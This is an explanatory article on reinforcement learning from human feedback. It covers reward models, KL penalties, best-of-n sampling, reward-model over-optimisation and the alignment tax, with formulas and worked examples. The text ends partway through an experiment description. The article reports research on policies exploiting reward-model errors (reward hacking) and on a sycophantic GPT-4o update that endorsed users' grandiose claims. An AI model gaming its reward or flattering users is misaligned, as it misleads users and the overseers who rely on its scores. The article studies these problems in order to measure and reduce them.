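# Reward-model over-optimisation and the alignment tax of RLHF compared with supervised fine-tuning

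## What are supervised fine-tuning, RLHF, over-optimisation and the alignment tax?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgements of their answers. People compare answers, a second neural network learns to predict which ones they will prefer, and the language model then learns to produce answers that this network scores highly. Developers usually apply RLHF after supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example answers. OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind all used SFT and then RLHF for their early chat assistants.

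RLHF can harm a language model in two ways. The reward model, which predicts preferences, makes errors, and a language model trained against it for long enough can learn to exploit them, so that its scores keep rising while its answers get worse. Researchers call this reward-model over-optimisation. Training may also weaken abilities that nobody meant to change, such as translation or reading comprehension, a loss usually called the alignment tax. The two problems have different causes and remedies, and either can occur without the other, though people often conflate them when they complain that RLHF makes models worse.

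### From pretraining to a reward model

A lot of later work builds on the pipeline in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which turned OpenAI's GPT-3 into a set of models called InstructGPT. To show what customers' requests were like, the researchers wrote prompts such as "List five ideas for how to regain enthusiasm for my career". That prompt can illustrate each step of the process.

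A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Pretraining adjusts the model's parameters on a very large body of text, mostly from the internet, so that it assigns high probability to the tokens that actually come next. The pretrained model has broad abilities but no particular tendency to act as an assistant. Given the career prompt, it may produce five ideas, or it may continue with another request of the same kind, since web pages also contain lists of writing exercises.

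SFT deals with this by example. A contractor writes a good answer to the career prompt, and the model trains to reproduce it. Ouyang and colleagues had about 40 contractors and some 13,000 training prompts for this stage. The loss, which training tries to make small, is the cross-entropy between the model's predictions and the contractor's text:

$$L_{\text{SFT}}(\pi) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

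Here x is the prompt, y₁ to y_T are the tokens of the contractor's answer, and π is the policy, the reinforcement learning term for the model viewed as a probability distribution over responses. A token in the contractor's answer adds 0.69 to the loss if the model gives it a probability of 0.5, but only 0.11 if the probability is 0.9.

The supervised fine-tuning loss uses no bad answers. Each demonstration shows one acceptable answer out of thousands, and the loss treats a harmless change of wording in much the same way as a change that makes the answer worse. Comparisons add the missing information by showing which of two answers is better. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) trained some networks to imitate good examples and others on ranked pairs, then tested how well each could pick out the better option. Training on pairs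 brought little benefit where answers were either right or wrong, as with code that passes or fails its tests. The networks trained on pairs did much better where quality came in degrees, as it does with summaries. The quality of career advice also comes in degrees.

So in the next stage the model writes several answers to the career prompt and a labeller ranks them. Ouyang and colleagues showed labellers between four and nine answers at a time, which gives between 6 and 36 pairs per prompt, and did this for 33,000 prompts. On these rankings they trained a reward model. It starts as a copy of the SFT model, but in place of the layer that outputs token probabilities it has one that outputs a single number, r(x, y), the score of response y to prompt x. Its loss is

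$$L_{\text{RM}}(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big)\right]$$

where y_w is the answer the labeller preferred, y_l is the other one, 𝔼 is the average over all comparisons, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into a probability. The assumption behind this is the Bradley–Terry model, a standard statistical model of paired comparisons: the difference between two scores equals the log odds that a person prefers the first answer to the second. Say one list of career ideas scores 1.5 and another 0.5. The reward model is then predicting that a labeller will choose the first with probability 0.73. If the labeller does, the pair adds 0.31 to the loss. If the labeller chooses the second, it adds 1.31, and training pulls the scores towards the opposite order.

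Only differences between scores enter the formula, so the zero point is arbitrary. Ouyang and colleagues shifted their scores so that the labellers' demonstrations averaged zero. The scores are also imperfect. When the team trained reward models on comparisons from four-fifths of the labellers, the models predicted 72.4% of those labellers' choices and 69.6% of the remaining labellers' choices. The labellers agreed with one another only 72.6% of the time, so much of the error probably reflects disagreement among people.

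### The RLHF objective and KL divergence

No human takes part in the last stage. The policy receives the career prompt and writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm changes the policy's parameters so that high-scoring answers become more probable. In early RLHF the algorithm was proximal policy optimisation (PPO). The quantity that training tries to raise is

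$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x, y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

D is the collection of prompts, and y ~ π means that the policy generates the responses. The first term is therefore the average score of the policy's own responses. This score is a proxy reward because it stands in for what people would think of those responses, which is the gold reward. The reference policy π_ref is a frozen copy of the SFT model from which training began, and β ≥ 0 sets how strongly the policy is penalised for moving away from it.

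The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL, measures the distance moved:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\Big[\sum_{y} \pi(y \mid x)\,\big(\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

The sum runs over every possible response. The divergence is measured in nats when natural logarithms are used. It is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as the trained policy favours responses that the SFT model would rarely have given. If training makes a particular numbered list of career ideas 20 times as probable as it was under the SFT model, the logarithm of that ratio is about 3, so with β at 0.1 the penalty lowers the list's reward by 0.3. Ouyang and colleagues included the penalty to limit over-optimisation. Most of their comparisons were between answers from SFT models, so a policy that stays close to those models keeps producing the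 kind of text on which the reward model was trained with human judgements.

KL is also the usual measure of how much a policy has been optimised, but it is an imperfect one. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) point out in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* that a policy can drift in ways unrelated to the reward, which increases KL without changing the proxy or gold reward. A small, well-aimed change can also alter behaviour a great deal while adding very little KL. They found that KL gives clean trends within one training method, but advise against using it to compare the amount of optimisation across methods.

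There is a way to optimise against a reward model without any reinforcement learning. In best-of-n sampling, the SFT model writes n answers to the career prompt and the system returns the one with the highest proxy reward. No parameter changes, yet the procedure as a whole is a new policy, and its distance from the old one has a simple formula, which Gao and colleagues take from earlier OpenAI work on summarisation:

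$$\mathrm{KL}_{\text{best-of-}n} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

To derive the formula, we rank all the SFT model's possible answers by proxy reward and let u, between 0 and 1, be the fraction that score below a given answer. For that answer to win, the other n − 1 samples must all score lower, so best-of-n multiplies its probability by n·uⁿ⁻¹. The divergence is the average logarithm of this factor over the winning answers, which is log n plus (n − 1) times the average of log u. The average of log u is −1/n, so the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. This assumes no ties; if answers can tie, the true divergence is no larger than the formula gives. For n = 16 the result is 2.77 − 0.94, or about 1.8 nats. For n = 1,000 it is about 6, and reaching 10 takes some 60,000 samples. Since the multiplying factor never exceeds n, best-of-16 can make an answer at most 16 times as probable, whereas reinforcement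 learning has no such limit.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a later alternative, trains the policy directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. It raises the probability of each preferred answer relative to the rejected one, measuring both against the reference policy. β again controls how far the policy may move from that reference.

### Over-optimisation and the alignment tax

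Over-optimisation is a fall in quality on the task that training is meant to improve. The proxy reward keeps rising, but the gold reward has peaked and is falling. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. Lambert, in *Over-Optimization and RLHF’s Bad Reputation*, a lecture from a course on RLHF, distinguishes it from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples but badly on fresh examples of the same task. An over-optimised policy scores well even on fresh prompts if the reward model does the scoring, so the problem appears only when its outputs are judged by a different standard.

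The alignment tax is a loss of performance on tasks the training did not target, such as translation when the model was trained for helpful chat. Lambert describes three cases that show how over-optimisation and the alignment tax can occur separately.

| Case | Quality on the trained task | Other abilities | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Fell: the model endorsed nearly anything users told it, and OpenAI withdrew the update after three days | Benchmarks looked good | Over-optimisation, no visible tax |
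| Alibaba's Qwen, 2023, after DPO | Rose: human preference ratings improved | Benchmark scores fell | Tax, no visible over-optimisation |
| The open model Tülu 3, 2024, after DPO | Rose: better chat | Mathematics, coding and instruction-following improved | Neither |

For GPT-4o, OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which outweighed the main reward signals during reinforcement learning. Users in the pre-release trial preferred the new version, and only expert testers remarked that something felt off. Whether quality fell therefore depends on whether the gold standard is considered judgement or a user's first reaction. Most people would choose considered judgement after reading the model's reply to a user who claimed to feel like a god and a prophet, which it called "incredibly powerful". Good benchmark results also can't rule out an alignment tax on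 abilities that the benchmarks don't test.

Which abilities count as "other" depends on the prompts used in the comparisons. Ouyang and colleagues classed 45.6% of the InstructGPT prompts as open-ended generation, 11.2% as brainstorming, which includes the career question, and 2.6% as questions to be answered from a supplied passage. With so few passage questions, it is reasonable to call a drop on a reading-comprehension test after this training a tax. If labellers had ranked answers to thousands of passage questions, the same drop would be a reason to suspect that the policy was exploiting the reward model.

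### How the term "alignment tax" narrowed

The term "alignment tax" originally had a much wider meaning. *Pop culture alignment research and taxes* credits the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky with the idea and the researcher Paul Christiano, later a member of the InstructGPT team, with spreading the term. The reading list in EA Forum's *Alignment tax* includes a 2017 piece by Yudkowsky on the extra development time needed to align an advanced AI. Christiano (2020), in the conference talk *Current work in AI alignment*, treated the tax as whatever one gives up by insisting on aligned systems, and discussed ways to reduce it. LessWrong's *Alignment Tax* also uses the term broadly, to include developer time, computing power and lost performance. In its account, the tax can range from zero, where nobody has a reason to deploy an unaligned system, to a level that eliminates all of the system's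 performance.

Askell and colleagues made the alignment tax measurable in language models, using a prompt rather than RLHF. The prompt was 4,600 words long and contained 14 invented conversations with a polite and accurate assistant. They ran the same tests with and without it, and also tested models trained to behave as if the prompt were there. On two tests of Python programming, the prompt made the smaller models worse but improved the models with 13 and 52 billion parameters. On Lambada, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, it caused a small loss that hardly varied with model size. They added that stronger interventions might reduce performance more. A few months later, Ouyang and colleagues used the term "alignment tax" for the drops they saw on public language benchmarks during RLHF, which is now its usual meaning in work on RLHF.

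Jan Leike, one of the two leaders of that team, then separated the term's meanings again in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*. A performance tax is a loss of ability compared with an unaligned baseline. A development tax is the labour, computing and money that alignment takes; Leike's rough guess for InstructGPT was 5 to 20% of GPT-3's development cost. A time-to-deployment tax is the delay between having a pretrained model and having one fit to release, which was about nine months for GPT-3 and closer to three once OpenAI could reuse its data and code. Such delays still occur. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, reported that OpenAI had held back GPT-6.1 Astra because, in the words of its head of safety systems, it "didn't quite meet the bar".

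Leike also proposed expressing the performance tax as the extra compute an aligned model needs to match the original model's performance. If the aligned model must always write two answers and keep the better one to do this, the tax is 100%. The tax can also be negative. Leike thought it was strongly negative for ordinary usefulness, because pretrained models are awkward to work with and most of OpenAI's customers preferred InstructGPT to base models of similar size.

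### The choice of baseline

A performance tax is measured against a baseline model, so its size depends on which baseline is chosen. Suppose a pretrained model scores 70 on a reading test, then 64 after SFT and 66 after RLHF. The final model scores four points lower than the pretrained model but two points higher than the SFT model. The first comparison includes the loss from SFT, while the second isolates the effect of RLHF.

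Leike defines the tax relative to the pretrained model, which suits a company that wants to know the total effect of alignment on its product. Anyone deciding whether to add RLHF after SFT needs a comparison with the SFT model. Ouyang and colleagues used both baselines in the same paper. They reported benchmark losses relative to GPT-3, but measured how often labellers preferred each model's answers to those of the largest SFT model. A reader who compares the two headline results may easily blame reinforcement learning for losses that SFT had already caused.

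Both baselines depend on the experimenters' choices. A pretrained model's score depends on how the tester words the question, and Askell and colleagues found that formatting details changed Lambada results far more than their alignment prompt did. An SFT model depends on how long it is trained. Ouyang and colleagues made 16 passes through their demonstrations, although the loss on held-out examples began to rise after the first, because longer training improved both reward-model scores and human ratings. They then used the reward model's scores to choose which SFT model to keep. Their SFT baseline had therefore already benefited somewhat from the preference data, and a team that stopped after one pass would have compared RLHF with a different model.

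The KL penalty measures how far the policy has drifted from the SFT model. Any abilities lost between pretraining and the end of SFT are already missing from that model, so raising β keeps the policy closer to a model that lacks them.

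## Does quality fall when a model is optimised too far against a reward model?

Quality falls when optimisation goes far enough. Researchers have seen this with human judges and, in much finer detail, in simulations that use another model in place of human judges. How soon quality falls depends heavily on the reward model. With a strong enough KL penalty, quality may level off instead of falling.

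### Evidence from human judges

The most direct evidence comes from *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020), an OpenAI study that predates InstructGPT and used RLHF to train models to summarise Reddit posts in fewer than 48 tokens. Each post came with a summary by its writer, which served as a fixed standard of comparison. Labellers preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter RLHF policy to the writers' own 61% of the time, compared with 43% for an SFT model ten times as large.

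The team also tested how far they could optimise a policy against a reward model before quality fell. They took an earlier reward model, trained on about 47,000 comparisons, and used PPO to train policies against it with different KL penalties. Labellers then compared each policy's summaries with the original posters' own. Light optimisation improved the summaries. With more optimisation, the labellers' preference fell further and further below what the reward model predicted, until the two were anti-correlated. One policy, with a KL divergence of 250 nats from the SFT model, wrote long, misspelt summaries, many of them ending in a plea for help, although they still conveyed the rough gist of the post.

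Stiennon and colleagues used best-of-n with up to 2,048 samples to optimise summaries against ROUGE, an older automatic score based on how much wording a summary shares with a reference summary. Human preference peaked sooner, and at a much lower level, than it did with any of the learned reward models they tried.

The PPO curve comes from one reward model and one narrow task. It shows that over-optimisation can lower quality as judged by people, but it can't show how the peak moves when the reward model is larger or trained on more data.

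Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, looked for the same problem in a general assistant at Anthropic. They split their human comparisons in half and trained a separate reward model on each half. Then they trained policies of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, against the first reward model and scored them with the second. The two models' scores agreed closely until about 150,000 training samples, then diverged, with the first model's scores higher.

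This test detects errors that a reward model learns from its particular sample of comparisons, but not errors that it would learn from either half of the data. If crowdworkers tend to reward confident wrong answers, for example, both reward models will learn to do so, and their scores will agree while the answers get worse. Bai and colleagues called the experiments inconclusive because the two models might fail together. A gap between the scores also doesn't by itself mean that quality has fallen, because it can open while both scores are still rising. One clearer sign of harm was that small policies trained against equally small reward models ended up with poor scores from a 52-billion-parameter reward model.

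Crowdworkers also compared snapshots from different points in the training of the final assistant. They found that it improved a good deal, but by much less than the reward model predicted. A significant part of the discrepancy arose because the predictions were based on single replies added to existing conversations, whereas the crowdworkers talked to the assistant from the first message.

Bai and colleagues also noticed that, for much of training, the reward rose in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence, a finding that later work built on. For small changes to the policy, KL grows with the square of the change, because it has its minimum, zero, at the starting policy. Reward has no minimum or maximum there, because the policy has not yet been optimised for it, so reward grows in direct proportion to the change. Reward is therefore proportional to the square root of KL.

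### A simulation with a known gold reward

Mapping the rise and fall in detail would take many human judgements, because each point on the curve needs enough of them to average out the noise. Gao and colleagues replaced the human judgements with scores from InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model, which they called the gold reward. They sampled pairs of answers and marked the one with the higher gold score as preferred, producing 100,000 artificial comparisons. They set aside a tenth of these for testing and used the rest to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They also trained two smaller models, but excluded them because they did little better than chance.

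Most of the experiments used a policy with 1.2 billion parameters, trained by SFT on the InstructGPT demonstrations. Gao and colleagues optimised it against each proxy by best-of-n sampling and, separately, by PPO with the KL penalty set to zero. They used the gold reward model to measure the results, not to optimise the policy. They then shifted and scaled the gold scores so that the starting policy averaged zero and a gain of 1 meant one standard deviation.

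On average, the gold reward rose and then fell while the proxy reward kept climbing. Scores on individual prompts were much less regular. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", a 12-million-parameter proxy scored "A sponge" highest out of ten answers. Out of 100, it scored an answer about a tornado highest. The tornado answer had a higher proxy score than "A sponge" (0.90 compared with 0.23) but a lower gold score (−0.34 compared with 0.48).

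### Two formulas for the gold reward

Gao and colleagues described the average curves in terms of d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. For best-of-n they found

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\text{bon}} - \beta_{\text{bon}}\, d)$$

and for reinforcement learning

$$R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\text{RL}} - \beta_{\text{RL}} \log d)$$

R is the gain in gold reward over the starting policy. In both formulas, α sets how quickly the gain builds up, and β sets how strongly further optimisation reduces it. The coefficients depend on the reward model and are unrelated to the strength of the KL penalty, which is also written β.

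The gain peaks where the slope of the curve is zero. For best-of-n, the formula multiplies out to α_bon d − β_bon d², which has slope α_bon − 2β_bon d. The peak and the gain there are therefore

$$d^* = \frac{\alpha_{\text{bon}}}{2\beta_{\text{bon}}}, \qquad R^* = \frac{\alpha_{\text{bon}}^2}{4\beta_{\text{bon}}}$$

The whole gain has gone by d = α_bon/β_bon, which is twice the distance of the peak and, since KL is d squared, four times its KL. For reinforcement learning the slope is α_RL − β_RL log d − β_RL, which gives

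$$d^* = \exp\!\left(\frac{\alpha_{\text{RL}}}{\beta_{\text{RL}}} - 1\right), \qquad R^* = \beta_{\text{RL}}\, d^*$$

With reinforcement learning, the gain lasts until d = exp(α_RL/β_RL), which is about 2.7 times the distance and 7.4 times the KL at the peak. Reinforcement learning loses its gains more slowly relative to where it peaks.

This example uses illustrative values, not the coefficients that Gao and colleagues fitted: α_bon = 0.8, β_bon = 0.16, α_RL = 0.45 and β_RL = 0.15. Best-of-n peaks at d = 2.5 (6.25 nats), with a gain of 1.00. Reinforcement learning peaks at d = e² ≈ 7.4 (about 55 nats), with a gain of 1.11.

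| KL from the starting policy (nats) | Samples needed for best-of-n | Gold gain, best-of-n | Gold gain, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 16 | 0.79 | 0.55 |
| 6.25 | about 1,400 | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| 10 | about 60,000 | 0.93 | 0.88 |
| 25 | about 200 billion | 0.00 | 1.04 |
| 55 | out of reach | – | 1.11 |
| 200 | out of reach | – | 0.74 |

With these coefficients, 16 samples achieve 79% of the maximum gain from best-of-n. Using 60,000 samples takes far more computation and gives a gain only 7% below the peak. Best-of-n can over-optimise, but the number of samples needed grows so fast that nobody is likely to take it very far past the peak, a limit that reinforcement learning doesn't have.

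The position of the reinforcement learning peak is also very sensitive to the coefficients, because their ratio is in an exponent. If β_RL in the example were 0.12 instead of 0.15, the peak would move from 55 nats to about 245 and the gain there would rise from 1.11 to 1.88. Anyone who used the formula to decide when to stop training would need to know β_RL quite precisely.

The formula for best-of-n has been tested more rigorously than the one for reinforcement learning. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing data only up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats), and it then correctly predicted the results of an experiment up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats). They tested the reinforcement learning formula by fitting it to the early part of each run and extrapolating to the rest, which is a weaker test because they had already seen the later data when they chose the formula. That formula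 also can't be right near the start of training, where it implies an infinitely steep rise. Versions without that defect either extrapolated worse or needed an extra coefficient. The proxy reward was harder to describe than the gold reward, and they found no satisfactory formula for it.

The square root has since gained some theoretical support. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, model the gold scores of possible responses as independent draws from a normal distribution. They prove that a policy within K nats of its starting point can then gain at most √(2K) standard deviations on average, however good its information about the rewards. This limits how fast the gold reward can rise as KL grows, but it doesn't explain the later fall, which comes from errors in the proxy.

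### The reward model, its data and the policy

Reward-model size had a large effect. With the same policy and the same 90,000 comparisons, larger proxies gave higher gold rewards, and the coefficients changed roughly with the logarithm of the number of parameters. For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues could use one value of α_RL for all the proxies, with only β_RL falling as proxy size increased. A larger reward model therefore gives about the same early progress per unit of distance but lets the policy move further before quality drops.

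Later experiments found an effect in the same direction. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025), which studied repeated rounds of RLHF, found that reward models with 160 million parameters consistently led to higher gold scores than those with 70 million. Bai and colleagues had already found that their larger reward models were more robust.

More comparisons helped too, though Gao and colleagues found the trend less tidy. Below about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size barely beat chance, and going over the same data again made little difference. A reward model that guesses at random has a loss of 0.693 (ln 2). One pass through 2,000 comparisons brought the average loss to 0.686, and four passes brought it to 0.684. One pass through 8,000 different comparisons brought it to 0.655. Surprisingly, larger reward models needed as much data as smaller ones to pass the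 threshold, and the researchers noted that some of OpenAI's other internal results contradicted this. The 2,000 figure may therefore be peculiar to their setup.

Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, measured the benefit of data differently, by calculating what share of the rise in proxy reward had no matching rise in gold reward, with both on the same scale. When they picked the best of 64 answers, this share was 42% for proxies trained on 5,000 comparisons, 25% for 20,000 and 17% for 80,000. Gao and colleagues had left open how the best attainable gain depends on the amount of preference data, and Aouad and colleagues have since fitted a law for it.

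Loss on held-out comparisons may not be enough to judge a reward model. Gao and colleagues suspected that two reward models with equal loss would hold up equally well under optimisation, whatever their size and training data, but found only weak evidence for this. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) reports experiments in which a perfectly accurate reward model improved the policy more slowly than less accurate ones did, because its scores barely varied across the policy's answers and so provided a weak training signal. With the inaccurate reward models, true reward levelled off sooner and could fall if training ran long enough. Accuracy therefore doesn't capture the difference between a reward model that improves the policy slowly but safely and one that improves it quickly but requires training to stop in time.

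Gao and colleagues compared policies of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters and saw no sign that the larger one found a reward model's errors faster. The larger policy started out better and gained less, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL and the gap between its proxy and gold rewards was nearly the same. Gao and colleagues called this result counterintuitive and pointed out that they had tried only two sizes.

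*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) reports on policies from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, trained against language models that write their verdicts as text. When the reward model reasoned before judging, the largest policy reached the highest peak but declined first. It peaked around step 130, the 4-billion-parameter policy around step 320, and the two smallest near the end of the run. When the reward model gave only an answer, larger policies did better across all the sizes tested.

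These results don't directly contradict the earlier ones, because training steps and KL are different measures, and a policy can peak early in training simply by moving quickly away from its starting point. But they suggest that a stopping point found with a small policy may be much too late for a large one. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) brings together other evidence, which is mixed. More capable agents have often exploited badly specified rewards more, but in one comparison of direct preference methods, a model with 6.9 billion parameters over-optimised less than one with 1 billion. The two-size experiment is not enough to show that policy size is irrelevant.

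### Reinforcement learning against best-of-n

Reinforcement learning moves much further in KL from the starting policy than best-of-n does before it produces the same improvement or the same damage. Best-of-n only selects among answers the starting policy already gives, whereas each PPO step updates the policy the previous step produced. Gao and colleagues found that, without a KL penalty, KL grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, which makes d roughly proportional to training time.

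Reinforcement learning and best-of-n look far more alike when compared at equal proxy reward. At first, reinforcement learning needed a larger rise in proxy reward to match best-of-n's gold reward, but its gold reward eventually peaked higher. Stiennon and colleagues had earlier found something similar with human labellers, who judged summaries from PPO and best-of-n to be about equally good at the same average proxy reward, although the PPO policy had moved further from the SFT model.

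### The KL penalty, and whether quality falls or levels off

Gao and colleagues also tested whether the KL penalty prevents over-optimisation. They trained 1.2-billion-parameter policies with different penalties against a proxy of the same size. At any given KL, a policy trained with a penalty had a higher proxy reward than one trained without, but its gold reward was no better. All the policies followed the same curve of gold reward against KL, and a stronger penalty only made them settle at a lower KL, so the penalty had the same effect on quality as stopping the training early.

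If this holds generally, developers who can measure true quality during training could leave out the penalty and stop at the peak, while others would still want some limit on drift, such as a penalty. But the researchers warned that this finding could be particularly sensitive to their settings, most of which were PPO's defaults. PPO itself also discourages large changes to the policy from one update to the next, which slows the growth of KL even when the explicit penalty is zero. The researchers didn't know why this seemed to cause less over-optimisation than the explicit penalty did.

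Wang and colleagues recently trained policies with between 1 and 2 billion parameters for 600 steps with a KL penalty of 0.005, using the average of two 8-billion-parameter reward models as the gold reward. The proxy reward rose steadily, but the gold reward levelled off. In one run, the gold reward peaked at step 370 and then showed no significant decline. By the end of training, between 41% and 66% of the rise in proxy reward was not matched by a rise in gold reward, depending on the combination of policy and proxy. The gold reward never ended more than 0.10 standard deviations below its peak.

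The gold reward didn't clearly fall, so this isn't over-optimisation in the strict sense. However, the policies were still exploiting the proxy, and further training raised their proxy scores without improving quality. A developer watching only the proxy reward would have seen steady progress.

Wang and colleagues attribute the levelling off to the KL penalty. This is plausible and fits the idea that a penalty stops a policy partway along the curve, but their direct evidence is thin. When they loosened the penalty to 0.001 in an exploratory run, the gold reward fell by 0.067 standard deviations from its peak, compared with at most 0.007 in single runs with tighter penalties of 0.01 and 0.05. However, the larger fall is within the range they saw across their main runs at a penalty of 0.005, so it could be ordinary variation.

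Quality can fall even with a KL penalty. Stiennon and colleagues used one for all the policies in their PPO test, and the weakly penalised ones got worse. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) shows the same thing in an example small enough to calculate exactly. The model has a short list of possible outputs, and the proxy overrates some rare, poor ones. For each strength of penalty, the calculation finds the distribution of outputs that best balances proxy reward and KL. As the penalty weakens, the true reward rises from 0.31 to about 0.67 and then drops to 0.40. The calculation involves no training instability or measurement noise, so the proxy's errors are enough to cause the fall.

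The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes the rise and fall in quality as remarkably consistent across alignment methods and model sizes. That seems right for the initial divergence between proxy reward and true quality, but whether quality then drops, and by how much, depends on how far the policy is optimised.

### From simulated judges to people

Gao and colleagues worried that their simulation might make over-optimisation look milder than it is. The gold reward model and its proxies all used the GPT-3 architecture, so if reward models resemble one another more than they resemble people, a proxy would share some of the gold model's mistakes. A second limitation was that they had fitted the formulas only to InstructGPT-style prompts, although they saw similar-looking curves in WebGPT, an OpenAI project in which a model answered questions by browsing the web.

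Later simulations address some of this. Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold model from a different family than their proxies. Wang and colleagues checked their gold reward against two language models unrelated to any of the policies, which agreed with it on about 85% and 86% of pairs. Their two gold reward models agreed with each other on 91%. These checks make it less likely that the gold reward was measuring a quirk of one model family, but they only compare models with other models.

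A larger problem is that a gold reward model only approximates what people want. In the riddle about holes and water, the winner among 30,000 samples was a rambling answer about potholes. The gold reward model scored it at 0.55, above the 0.48 it gave the correct answer, a sponge. Human labels have a similar weakness, because labellers sometimes choose an answer that only appears to be what they want. Gao and colleagues regarded this mismatch between labels and intentions as a second source of over-optimisation and the main thing their experiments left out.

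Their results are therefore most useful for comparing setups. For example, a policy can probably be optimised further against a larger reward model, or one trained on more data, before quality suffers. Finding the number of nats at which a real assistant's quality peaks requires judgements of that assistant's own answers. Researchers are trying to get more information from such judgements. *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings* (2026) uses several ratings of each item to forecast how much optimising against a given proxy will improve human-judged quality, though only while the policy stays close to its starting point.

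## Do more preference data, fresh labels or direct preference methods prevent it?

None of these fully prevents over-optimisation. More comparisons let a policy improve further before its quality peaks, but each tenfold increase in data helps less than the last. Fresh labels on the policy's latest answers also help, although in the main experiment so far they did not restore the quality of a policy that had already over-optimised. Direct methods such as DPO have no separate reward model, but the quality of the policies they train can peak and fall in much the same way.

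### How far more comparisons raise the peak

Gao and colleagues found that more data led to higher gold rewards, but no tidy law relating the two. Aouad and colleagues derived one from the model behind their √(2K) limit, in which gold rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution. Here its standard deviation is σ, and each prompt makes a random fraction p of a large pool of responses suitable as answers. Annotators compare M pairs of responses without knowing which prompt will come up. The policy then uses the comparisons to choose a suitable response, while staying within K nats of a starting policy that ignores rewards. The average gain in gold reward over the starting policy, Δ, can't exceed

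$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

The smaller of the two quantities in the brackets sets the limit. If K is smaller, the policy hasn't moved far enough to use all the information in the comparisons. If the logarithm is smaller, the data set the limit, and extra drift can't raise it. The fraction p represents how well comparisons carry over between prompts, since a larger p means more of the compared responses are relevant to any new prompt.

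The limit from K follows from a standard inequality. For any function f, its average under one distribution is at most the KL divergence from a second distribution plus the logarithm of the average of eᶠ under the second. Here the two distributions come from the trained and starting policies, and f is t(R − μ), where R is the chosen response's gold reward, μ is the mean reward and t is any positive number. Under the starting policy R behaves like an ordinary draw from the normal distribution, so the average of eᶠ is at most exp(t²σ²/2). Dividing through by t gives

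$$\Delta \le \frac{K}{t} + \frac{t\sigma^2}{2}$$

The right-hand side is smallest when t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K).

The limit from M arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses. The data contain no information about the rest of the pool, so choosing from the rest gains nothing on average. Of the compared responses, at most 2pM on average suit the prompt. Even a policy that always found the best of these would gain only the amount by which the maximum of about 2pM normal draws exceeds the mean, which grows very slowly with the number of draws. Replacing K with log(1 + 2pM) in the earlier method gives a limit of σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)). Both limits hold however developers train the reward model, even if the annotators sometimes choose the worse response.

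For example, σ could be 1 and p 0.001, with no limit on how far the policy can move. These values are illustrative, since nobody has measured p for a real assistant.

| Comparisons | log(1 + 2pM), in nats | Ceiling on the gain, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 4.1 | 2.9 |
| 300,000 | 6.4 | 3.6 |
| 3 million | 8.7 | 4.2 |
| 30 million | 11.0 | 4.7 |

Increasing the number of comparisons from 300,000 to 3 million raises the ceiling from about 3.6 to 4.2, and the next 27 million add only another 0.5. The KL at which the data become the constraint (middle column) rises by about 2.3 nats for every tenfold increase in data, so Aouad and colleagues recommend increasing the KL budget with the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

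Aouad and colleagues also prove that a policy can achieve a gain that grows in the same way as the ceiling, with log(p√(2M)) in place of log(1 + 2pM), if the comparisons are well chosen and the proxy is ideal. Their construction compares every pair among about √(2M) responses and needs p√(2M) to be at least 4. At p = 0.001 that takes 8 million comparisons, so this guarantee doesn't cover the first three rows of the table.

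The ideal proxy scores each response at its expected gold reward given the comparisons. Any policy that relies on the same comparisons then gets, on average, a gold reward equal to its proxy score, so raising the proxy score can't lower quality. This isn't guaranteed for trained reward models. The law therefore describes how high the peak can be, but not how steeply quality falls afterwards.

### Testing the data law

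Aouad and colleagues tested the shape of the law with a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, with 300 per prompt, so the larger datasets covered more prompts. They then sampled 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts, applied best-of-n with each proxy, and recorded the highest average gold reward at any n.

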